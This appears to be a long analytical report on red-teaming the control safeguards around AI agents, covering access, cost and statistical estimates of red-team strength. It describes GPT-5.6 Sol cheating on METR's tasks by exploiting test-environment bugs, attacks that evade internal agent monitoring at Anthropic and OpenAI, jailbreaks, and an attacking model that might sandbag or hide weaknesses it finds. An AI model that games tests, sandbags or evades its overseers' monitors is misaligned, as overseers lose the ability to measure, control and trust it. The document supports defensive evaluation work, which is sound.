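For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR published in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer guardrails), and the raw reasoning text. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier risk assessment and a guide to setting up Codex, its software for coding agents.

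On Charnock and colleagues' scale, this is black-box access with some added information, because the list doesn't include training the model further or seeing its activations. The railfree version helps with refusals, and the guide helps with a poor set-up. METR had only the model's outputs and written reasoning to check for sandbagging.

METR was measuring capability rather than testing safeguards. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It uses the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had run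 in the same agent software. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

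The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same. A likely reason is that the few long tasks carry a lot of weight. If the model passes most of them, the task length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the longest task, so METR has to extrapolate. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it doesn't solve the problem.

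METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Information from the developer thus partly made up for the test's limits. Measurement is getting harder, according to the title of METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

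A control red team also has to decide before it starts how to score runs that exploit loopholes in the test environment. The usual answer, marking them all as failures, may be wrong for control evaluations. Exploiting loopholes is much of what an attacker does, so a team that scores this way will underrate its attacker. If the team counts them all as successes, it may blame the safeguards for flaws that exist only in the test environment. A better rule is to count such a run as a successful attack if the company's real systems have the same flaw.

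### Two recipients with the same safeguards

Suppose two developers adopt the same monitor. One trains its own model, and the other builds its agents on another company's model, which it can access only through an interface.

A developer can, in principle, have every kind of access in this section to its own model. It can keep a version from before refusal training, train an attacker further and read all the activations. Samwald and colleagues assume that a signatory has sufficient visibility into any model it developed itself. How well it uses that visibility depends on its skills and computing budget.

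A developer that uses a provider's model through an interface has full access to its own systems but little access to the model. Its staff can play the agent by hand, using the agent's accounts and permissions, so they can test the isolation and the human review as thoroughly as anyone. Their access to the model is close to what Charnock and colleagues describe as no access before release. The provider's guardrails can hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave too few runs for reliable statistics.

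| Kind of attack | Developer with its own model | Developer behind an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Staff carry it out by hand | Yes | Yes |
| The ordinary model agrees to carry it out | Yes | Yes, within the provider's limits |
| The ordinary model refuses | Yes, with a helpful-only version | Only if the provider supplies such a version |
| The model needs further training to do it well | Yes | Only if the interface offers training and accepts the data |
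| The team needs activations to see whether the model is trying | Yes | Only if the provider grants access to them |

Some interfaces let customers train a model; Charnock and colleagues mention GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. But they list training without filters as a special form of access, so a customer may not be able to train a model to attack.

If the second developer's staff attack by hand and fail to get past the permissions, that is real evidence that the permissions work, though the model may act faster and keep trying for longer than people would. The developer learns very little about the monitor if it catches a weak attempt by the ordinary model.

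The developer could use an open-weight model as a stand-in and train it freely. The stand-in might be weaker than the model its agents run on, though, and then the measured catch rate is again too high. A version that doesn't refuse is probably the most useful thing to ask the provider for, since the developer can already run the provider's model against its own safeguards.

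## How much time, staff and money does it take, and how much can AI systems save?

A red team also needs enough time to use its access. Few published reports of red-teaming exercises include how long they lasted, so the best direct evidence comes from two exercises in 2026, in which Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside researchers work inside the company and attack the systems that monitor its AI agents.

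### Two exercises inside AI companies

At Anthropic, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security around the company's internal agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's publications list, *Updates*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* notes that an Anthropic employee started the collaboration. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, identifies the attacker as David Rein. It says his task was to imagine he was an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and work out how to start AI agents running inside the company without getting caught.

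Rein found weaknesses in the agents' permissions, in how much of their work the monitoring covered, and in the monitors themselves. Anthropic fixed at least one within a day and was patching the others as he found them. He judged that Anthropic could not rely on its monitoring to catch any given harmful action, but that the monitoring would catch, within days or at most weeks, a model that kept misbehaving.

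METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that the two had access to internal code, documentation and some of the technical staff. They aimed to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or get around the monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when they published.

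The researchers also estimated that the monitoring system could cover only about 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. If a monitor covers 75 per cent of the traffic and catches 99 per cent of the harmful actions in that share, it catches about 74 per cent of harmful actions that are spread evenly over all the traffic, but none from an agent that confines them to the other 25 per cent. A developer with good records can estimate this coverage without inventing any attacks, so a small developer might sensibly start there.

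If everyone kept ordinary working weeks, Rein worked about 15 days and the two researchers at OpenAI had 16 days each. That is about 47 person-days in total, less than a quarter of one employee's working year. In that time, small, skilled teams with deep access still found new weaknesses at two leading AI companies. But neither exercise shows how many weaknesses remained. Rein suspected that Anthropic's system contained at least 5 to 20 basic flaws that agents could find and use. This was only a guess, although few people outside Anthropic were better placed to make one.

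The 47 days understate the staff time the exercises took, because they leave out the employees who answered questions, accompanied the researchers at OpenAI and made the repairs. A recipient developer's own engineers would probably also need longer than people whose job is testing AI agents. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic was the first company to invite an outside analyst to stress-test its systems in this way. A first search tends to find the easy weaknesses, so another three weeks would probably turn up fewer.

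### Better safeguards take longer to test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured how long its experts need to break the safeguards that stop AI models from helping with harmful requests. The experts look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across many kinds of harmful request, and have found one in every system they tested. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long on the newer of two models released six months apart. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports about the same proportional increase, from ten minutes to seven hours over six months.

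Xander Davies, who leads a red team at the institute, attributes this improvement to engineering investment rather than to more intelligent models. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

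In 2026 the institute took about six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. The attackers in the exercise at OpenAI also found a weakness and had no chance to confirm the repair. A developer planning its own tests should set aside days for retesting, or it will have to take the blue team's word that the repairs work.

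Jailbreaking takes hours rather than weeks partly because the expert sees at once whether the model complied, and can start with methods that worked on earlier models. A control red team has to learn how one company's systems fit together before it can make a serious attempt. A developer therefore can't use the institute's figures to estimate how many days a control evaluation needs, but the figures do show how a fixed time limit can hide weaknesses. A team limited to one hour would have broken the older model in 10 minutes and reported no jailbreak for the newer one, although both could be broken. If a developer improves its monitors but gives the red team the same number of days as before, the team may miss some attacks only because it ran out of time.

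Evaluators can show this by publishing the effort along with the result. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, does so in dollars. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That figure is more informative than a report that no jailbreak was found, because readers can judge whether a real attacker would spend more.

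### Twenty business days

In Appendix 3.4 of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice, Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate length for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. This includes designing or adapting the evaluation, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI were slightly shorter, but neither was meant to test all of the company's safeguards.

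A recipient developer may well need longer than 20 days, because the period has to suit the novelty of the method and a control evaluation will be new to most recipients. The figure also doesn't specify the amount of work, since one person and ten people can both work for 20 days. Staffing has to be "adequate", and a signatory that engages outside evaluators may rely on their assurance that it is. The computing budget must allow for long runs, several runs at once and re-runs. A red team needs the re-runs to check that its best-looking attack was not just lucky.

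The drafters wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the obligations for systemic risk. Many recipient developers will fall outside that group and can treat the 20 days as a benchmark.

### An illustrative budget

Every figure in this budget is invented except the 20 days. In each round, four people, who should be enough to cover the five skills a control red team needs, work for 20 business days, or 80 person-days in total. Four rounds a year take 320 person-days, or about one and a half full-time posts at 220 working days each. A person-day costs $1,500, including overheads.

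| Item | Assumption | Person-days a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 4 people, 20 days, 4 rounds | 320 | $480,000 |
| Test environment | 60 days to build, then 10 days' upkeep a round | 100 | $150,000 |
| Repairs and retests | 5 weaknesses a round, 8 days each | 160 | $240,000 |
| Computing | $25,000 a round | none | $100,000 |
| Total | | 580 | $970,000 |

The attacks are only about half of the cost. Including the test environment and the repairs, the programme needs a little over two and a half posts. A developer that budgets only for the red team will have no staff to repair the weaknesses the team finds.

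The figure of one and a half posts for the attacks is also misleading, because a developer can't hire one and a half people with all the necessary skills. The work takes four people 80 days each, more than a third of their working year. A large company can move people between projects, but a small developer may have to take its best engineers off product work four times a year.

To see which assumption matters most, double each one in turn and leave the others alone.

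| Assumption doubled | New total | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds a year | $1,850,000 | 91% |
| Cost of a person-day | $1,840,000 | 90% |
| People in the team, or days in a round | $1,450,000 | 49% |
| Weaknesses found in a round, or days to repair each | $1,210,000 | 25% |
| Computing | $1,070,000 | 10% |
| Days to build the test environment | $1,060,000 | 9% |

The number of rounds is the assumption to examine first. It has almost the same effect on the total as the cost of a person-day, but a developer knows roughly what it pays its staff, while the number of rounds depends on how often its systems change. The total is $310,000 with one round a year and $2,730,000 with one a month, almost nine times as much.

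Computing could cost more than everything else for a developer that trains a large model to attack. At $250,000 a round, it would come to $1 million a year, more than all the staff time. A developer that only runs an existing model against its monitors can keep computing costs low.

Money may also be easier to find than people. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, for projects that include evaluating monitoring systems. But it sent only one person to Anthropic and one to OpenAI, though the companies may have wanted small teams.

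### What forces a repeat

A developer can't rely on its own old results for long because the set-up that produced them changes. It can't inherit another developer's results for much the same reason. Some changes require a complete new round, and others only part of one.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may be able to carry out attacks that the old model couldn't | Everything, starting with elicitation |
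| New tool | It may allow an action that no safeguard covers | Attacks that use the tool, alone and with older tools |
| Wider permissions | An attack that failed for lack of permission may now work | Those failed attacks, and new ones on whatever the agent can now reach |
| Changed safeguards | A repair may create a new weakness | Every attack that worked before, and new ones against the changed part |

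Monitors and models change on different schedules. *Red-teaming auto mode* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo attacked Anthropic's "auto mode", a system that decides whether to allow or block a coding agent's next action. Apollo recommended improvements, which Anthropic implemented. Apollo expects to run such campaigns periodically, separately from model releases. A new version of a monitor would trigger one, and so would rising risk from the models, for example if they began to take irreversible dangerous actions by mistake. Apollo offers these campaigns to developers, so it benefits from frequent testing, but its point about separate schedules is sound, because a company that tests only when it releases a model will miss any weakness that a monitor update introduces between releases.

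Safeguards can change during the test. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system while METR and Redwood were attacking it, so the researchers assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July. They published their findings three months later, on 22 October. The expansion may have made the system safer, but the findings can't confirm that.

Under the EU code, signatories review their whole safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it no longer works. Such grounds include safeguards becoming materially less effective or a model's capabilities materially changing. Between full assessments, they run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as a stage of development, an amount of training compute or a change in what the model can access. They needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

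Yearly control evaluations would be too infrequent for a developer that changes models quickly. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. By September it was summarising an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, so a clean result from March would no longer have applied to the newest model.

Partial repeats make frequent testing practical. In the illustrative budget, a developer that changes its model every three months and its monitor every month would need 12 full rounds a year, or 960 person-days of attacks, if it repeated everything each time. If it instead ran four full rounds and eight short ones, each taking two people three days, it would need 368 person-days. This saving of more than 60 per cent depends on correctly judging that a change affects only one part of the system. A small change to what the monitor can read might affect every attack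 in the test.

### What automation saves

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) claims that an AI agent can cut red-teaming from weeks to hours. A person describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scoring methods, runs the attacks and reports the results. In the paper's case study, about 85 per cent of the agent's attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model succeeded, and no human wrote any code.

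All three authors work for Dreadnode, which makes the software the agent uses, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They also chose an easy target, Llama Scout, an open-weight model from 2025. Davies found open-weight models much easier to compromise than closed ones. The case study tested whether the agent could get a model to produce harmful content, not whether it could get an action past a company's monitors, permissions and human reviewers, which is what a control evaluation tests.

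Dheekonda and colleagues hope to save the weeks that people spend assembling attacks, prompt transformations and scoring code, and rebuilding them when the results disappoint. A control red team does this work too, but it also has to learn the company's systems, choose goals and judge which findings are serious. Its 20-day round might consist of five days learning the systems, three planning, eight building and running attacks, and four on analysis and reporting. If automation cut the eight days to one, the round would take 13 days. Over four rounds this would save 112 person-days, or $168,000, about 17 per cent of the illustrative budget. Even if building and running the attacks took no time, a round would last 12 days.

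Automation could also raise the total cost. If the faster team finds ten weaknesses a round instead of five, repairs cost another $240,000 and the budget grows to $1,042,000. The developer would get more safety for its money, but it shouldn't buy the software expecting a smaller bill.

Human experts already automate some of the repetitive work in red teaming. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team at the UK institute first asked one system directly for instructions to make a lethal mixture. When the system refused, the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it complied.

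A control red team can probably save the most on repeat tests. In its pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions and also ran fixed monitoring benchmarks. Once a team has prepared such tests, it can rerun them on each new version of the monitor, with little human work, to check whether old weaknesses have returned. To find new weaknesses, a person or a model still has to come up with new attacks.

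In early 2026, models were poor at judging which attack strategies would work. Rein collected 16 strategies that were effective against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that were not. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart, according to 80,000 Hours. With only 32 strategies, the measurement is rough, since a model that is right 60 per cent of the time would score 50 per cent or lower about one time in six. The result still suggests that Rein's judgement was more useful than any number of extra attempts by the models, though newer models may do better.

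METR found more broadly in the same period that agents were much weaker at tasks where they couldn't make many small attempts and improve from quick feedback. This helps explain the contrast with Llama Scout, because a search for jailbreaks gives feedback after every prompt, while an attack on live monitoring gives little and may start an investigation if it fails. A developer can supply this feedback in a test environment by telling the model after each attempt whether the monitor noticed. That would make the days spent building the environment more valuable. The practice might also make the attacker stronger than an agent that has to succeed without it, so the developer would be more likely to overestimate the danger than to underestimate it.

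### Access to strong models, and whether they attack in earnest

A recipient developer may be unable to get the model that would most help its red team. The Decoder reports that when the UK institute published its tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI already offered that model to the public, while Anthropic still limited Claude Mythos to a small group. A developer outside such a group has to automate its attacks with a weaker model. If the sharing developer used a model that nobody else can run, the recipient can't repeat the original test even with the same instructions and code.

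The model may also refuse to write attacks. Unless the provider makes an exception for the red team, people have to write the attacks themselves or spend part of their 20 days trying to persuade the model.

The developer's own model has the abilities that the test is about, which may make it a natural choice of attacker, but if it really does intend harm, it may sandbag. It could even find a serious weakness and leave it out of its report, so the test would reveal the weakness to the model but not to the developer.

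Developers face a similar problem with monitors. 80,000 Hours explains that AI companies generally use their own models to monitor their own agents, partly because getting permission to use another company's model is a hassle. They can test such a monitor by showing it invented examples of bad behaviour and checking whether it raises an alarm. But as of May 2026, companies mostly did not regard collusion between models as a problem yet and were not running these tests at scale. A red team could likewise plant a known flaw and check whether the attacking model reports it, though a model that recognised the planted flaw could report that one and leave out the rest.

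Another company's model is less likely to share a goal with the agent it attacks, but it may be weaker or may refuse the task. An older model from the same developer may be easier to trust, but it will probably miss attacks that the new model could find.

How much the developer has to trust the model depends on the job. If the model reports a weakness, engineers can reproduce it, so the model's motives don't matter. If it reports finding nothing, it may not have tried, so people should still look for new attacks themselves before the developer relies on that result. Re-running old attacks requires much less trust, because the team knows how well each attack went last time and can investigate if the model suddenly performs it badly.

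## How can anyone tell whether the red team was strong enough?

A clean result can mean that the safeguards are strong or that the red team was too weak to beat poor ones. To tell which, a reader needs an estimate of the team's detection power, the probability that it finds a serious weakness if there is one.

### What a clean result does to the odds

Imagine 200 developers, half of which have a serious weakness in their safeguards. Each has its own red team, and none of the teams raises a false alarm. If every team has a detection power of 0.9, the teams find 90 of the 100 weaknesses and miss 10. The 100 developers without a serious weakness also get clean results, so 10 of the 110 clean results (9 per cent) are wrong. If every team has a detection power of 0.2, the teams miss 80 weaknesses, and 80 of the 180 clean results (44 per cent) are wrong.

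This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If *p* is the chance of a serious weakness before the test and *d* is the detection power, then:

chance of a weakness after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Detection power | Chance of a weakness after a clean result, if it was 50% before | If it was 80% before |
|---|---|---|
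| 0.2 | 44% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 29% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 4% |

The last column may be the more realistic, since the researchers who attacked monitoring systems inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 found new weaknesses at both. A developer that starts with an 80 per cent expectation of a serious weakness, and gets a clean result from a team with a detection power of 0.7, should still think a serious weakness is more likely than not.

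Repeating the test with a weak team can make up for its low detection power only if each round is a fresh chance to find the weakness. In that case, about ten clean rounds from a team with a detection power of 0.2 provide as much evidence as one from a team with 0.9. But if the team missed the weakness because none of its members can test the isolation, they will miss it in later rounds too.

### How much evidence one test can give

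*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a July 2026 preprint, uses the likelihood ratio to work out how much evidence a clean result provides for different kinds of test. The ratio is the probability of the result if the risk is elevated, divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. Multiplying the odds that the risk is elevated before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a clean result is more reassuring the closer its ratio is to 0. The red teams above never raise false alarms, so the ratio for a clean result is 1 − *d*, which is 0.1 for the strong team and 0.8 for the weak one.

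For a fixed list of *n* test prompts, none of which produces a harmful output, the formula is:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − elevated harm rate) / (1 − acceptable harm rate)]ⁿ

Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 0.001 and an acceptable rate of 0.0005. The ratio is 0.77, so a clean result lowers a 50 per cent chance of elevated risk only to about 44 per cent. The drop is small because even at the elevated rate, most runs of 520 prompts would produce no harmful output. If both rates were ten times as high, the ratio for 520 prompts would be 0.07, and a clean result would lower the chance to about 7 per cent.

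As the harm gets rarer, a clean result must cover many more prompts to cut the odds of an elevated rate tenfold. In each row of this table, the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate.

| Elevated harm rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 |

A developer that can run at most 100,000 prompts can get a tenfold cut for elevated rates above roughly 1 in 22,000. For rarer harms, 100,000 prompts are too few, and Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence. The largest of the paper's eight test suites has 2,100 prompts.

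If agents would attack only on one rare kind of task, a developer that just watches them do ordinary work and counts the harmful actions that nobody caught is in the second regime. A skilled red team can do much better by seeking out that kind of task. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the risk is elevated and 10 per cent if it is acceptable. If one such campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is one ninth, or 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds that the risk is elevated. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence at the 0.001 rate.

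The gap between those two percentages matters more than the first one alone. If a team also reports success 85 per cent of the time against acceptable safeguards, perhaps because it counts trivial flaws, a clean result gives only about 0.6 bits of evidence that the safeguards are acceptable. When a developer advertises its red team's high success rate, readers therefore also need to know how often the team reports success against acceptable safeguards.

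Kaur also proposes setting the required strength by comparing the harm from using an unsafe system with the harm from an unnecessary delay. If the first is 100 times as great, the developer should go ahead only when the odds of elevated risk are 1 to 100 or lower. If the odds start out even and there are no false alarms, this requires a detection power of 0.99. If the harm is only ten times as great, 0.9 is enough. Three independent campaigns like the one in Kaur's illustration would also meet the 1-to-100 standard, but two would fall just short, with odds of 1 to 81.

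These results hold only if the trials are roughly independent, a fixed rule decides what counts as harm, and the test resembles real use. A red team that makes 100 attempts, each based on what it learned from the last, has run one trial rather than 100. To run a second trial, someone has to start again without the first team's notes. Kaur thinks miscounting trials is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formulas in their own favour.

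The rates of 90 and 10 per cent are also invented. Kaur recommends estimating the first with a positive control, which means testing a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and seeing how often the procedure brings it out. The second is harder to estimate because it requires a system known to be acceptable.

Kaur, the paper's only author, works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. Kaur acknowledges that the paper's mathematics is elementary and goes back to a 1983 result, so readers can check the formulas with a calculator, but they will find it much harder to check the rates a developer puts into them.

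### Planting weaknesses for the red team to find

In a control evaluation, the positive control is a set of safeguards with known weaknesses. Someone outside the red team plants, say, ten weaknesses in a copy of the safeguards, records them privately and lets the team attack as usual. If the team finds seven, its detection power for weaknesses of that kind is about 0.7.

Planting ten weaknesses gives only a rough estimate of a red team's detection power. If the team finds seven of them, its true detection power could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If a real weakness was as likely as not before the test, the chance that one exists after the team finds nothing could then be anywhere from 6 to 39 per cent. To show with the same confidence that its detection power is at least 90 per cent, a team would have to find all of 29 planted weaknesses. For 99 per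 cent, it would have to find all of 299, and no developer is likely to plant that many.

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues trace the method to a 1972 report by Mills, who worked at IBM and wanted to estimate how many defects remained in a program. They also cite the main objection, that planted defects tend to be much easier to find than natural ones. If this is also true of safeguards, the team's real detection power is below 0.7.

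A large recent trial of the method was a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists together found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86 per cent, compared with 37 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier. The combined score doesn't show how well any one system did. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, but nobody knows how many real flaws the software contained, so we can't tell whether they found those at a similar rate. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63, which raised the score from 77 to 86 per cent. A developer that plants weaknesses should settle the list before the test starts.

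How someone plants weaknesses can matter even more than how many they plant. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and in 58 per cent with the best extra tool. With that tool, its success rate rose to 86.6 per cent on one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when they also had the stronger training against confessing.

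A developer could therefore make the same red team look strong or weak by choosing how to plant the weaknesses. The scoring was also generous, since one correct guess in ten counted as a success. A control red team that reported ten suspected weaknesses, nine of which didn't exist, would waste a lot of the blue team's time.

A developer can also test a red team on real weaknesses instead of artificial ones. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a method for ordinary software in which one team finds flaws, nobody fixes them, and the developer checks whether a second team finds them too. A developer testing its safeguards could leave the flaws in an isolated copy while it repairs the live system. *MobileCybench* (2026) used 24 real flaws in mobile apps, of which AI agents together found 19, or 79 per cent. However, the benchmark's creators had discovered 23 of the 24, so the list leaves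 out any flaw that was too hard for them to find. The agents' share of all the flaws in those apps is probably lower.

### Comparing two independent teams

The other well-known method is to have two teams attack the same version of the safeguards without talking to each other, then compare their lists. It needs no planted weaknesses. Suppose the first team finds 12 weaknesses, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so one might guess that it found half of all the weaknesses. Since it found 10, that suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 remain.

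estimated total = (found by the first team × found by the second) / found by both

Biologists use this formula to count animals they can't see all at once. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) proposes using it for security flaws and explains it with a pond. If you catch and mark 41 frogs, then later catch 62 and find marks on 6 of them, the pond has about 424 frogs. Geer recommends a small correction, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. This lowers the estimate to 377 frogs, and the total in the example of the two red teams from 20 to about 19. The correction also gives an answer when the teams have no findings in common, where the simple formula would divide by zero.

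The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of shared weaknesses. With 7 instead of 6, about 2 weaknesses would remain undiscovered, and with 5, about 7 would. Deciding which findings are the same therefore requires care. One team might report that the monitor ignores a certain kind of file, and the other that it missed a particular action involving such a file. Counting these as one weakness increases the overlap and makes the safeguards look better. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives this difficulty as one reason the method fails for fuzzing, in which a program sends software huge numbers of automated inputs to make it crash.

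Briand and colleagues tested such estimates on inspections by software professionals at NASA, where they knew how many defects each document contained. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none of the formulas was accurate enough. With four or five inspectors, the best formulas were typically off by 5 to 16 per cent. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) reports a more encouraging result. In its simulations, the corrected formula led to better decisions about whether to reinspect a document than the usual practice of never reinspecting. A two-team estimate may therefore be good enough to justify another search, but it is a poor reason to stop searching.

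### Why similar teams miss the same weaknesses

The formula assumes that a weakness found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Teams with the same training or tools break this assumption, because the same weaknesses are easy for both to find. Suppose shared habits increase the overlap in the example from 6 weaknesses to 8. The estimated total falls from 20 to 15, of which the teams have found 14. The search now looks almost complete, although the teams have found fewer different weaknesses than before.

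Weaknesses that neither team knows how to find cause a bigger error. If the safeguards contain the 20 weaknesses in the original example plus 10 that only a machine-learning specialist would notice, two teams without such a specialist will still find 12 and 10, with 6 in common. The formula again gives 20, so the developer believes 4 weaknesses remain when there are 14.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of cases of a disease from the overlap between records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that in France, the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis in one database are often the people who report it to the others. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The review recommends at least three sources, because nobody can check whether two are independent without a third.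 Geer likewise suggests three or more independent attacks on the same target.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates how many faults remain in software. They proposed correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience, which a developer running its first control evaluation does not have.

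The estimate can also be far too high. This happens if one team attacks only the monitor and the other only the isolation, because their findings will barely overlap. It also happens if the blue team repairs the first team's findings before the second team starts. For this check, both teams need the same goals and the same unrepaired version of the system.

Professional security testers can differ widely in what they find, even when they attack the same target. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals to each spend at least ten hours attacking a university network of about 8,000 machines. Individual testers made between 3 and 13 valid findings, and together they found 49 different flaws. Most testers found the same two flaws, but most of the others were each found by only one or two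 people. No tester found more than 27 per cent of the group's total.

Every tester still found at least one critical flaw, so any one of the ten was enough to show that a network this weak had serious problems. If the university had fixed everything except one obscure flaw, most of them would probably have missed it. A developer whose safeguards have been through several rounds of testing is closer to that situation, and should want to know how well its red team finds obscure weaknesses.

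In a security test at a university, all ten human testers missed a flaw on an old server because their browsers could not open its page, although six of them found the same flaw on a newer server. An AI agent that worked without a browser found the flaw on the old server, but it missed a more serious flaw that eight of the ten people found, because it struggled with graphical screens. Comparing the ten people's results with one another could not have revealed the flaw on the old server. A developer that already has a human red team is therefore likely to gain more from a second team that works differently than from one with the same tools. The comparison was small, and the testers had much less time than the one to two weeks of a typical engagement. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

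### Plotting findings over time

A developer with only one team can record when the team finds each new weakness and check whether it is still finding more. In this invented example, two teams each find 14 weaknesses in 20 days.

| Days | New weaknesses, team 1 | New weaknesses, team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 3 |
| 9–12 | 3 | 3 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 |
| 17–20 | 0 | 3 |

Both teams found the same number of weaknesses. Team 1 may have found most of those it can find, but team 2 would very likely find more if it carried on, so its developer should extend the test.

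Geer describes a way to estimate how many weaknesses remain from how fast the rate of discovery falls. If a team finds 8 weaknesses in its first week and 4 in its second, with equal effort, the first week seems to have found half of them. That suggests 16 in all, of which 4 are left. If the team instead finds 7 in the second week, the same reasoning gives 64 in all, with 49 left. In that case, repairing the 15 known weaknesses would do little for safety, and the developer might do better to redesign the safeguards.

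For automated attacks, *STADS* (2018) borrows a formula from ecologists who estimate how many species they have yet to see. The estimated chance that the next test will reveal a new weakness is the number of weaknesses seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 1,000 tests turned up five weaknesses once each, the chance is about 1 in 200. The method can also put a limit on the remaining risk after a run with no findings, but only for weaknesses that the same tool could find. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* concludes that 300 hours of fuzzing without a finding is weak evidence about the flaws that remain. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because a tool can find every flaw within its reach and still miss all the others.

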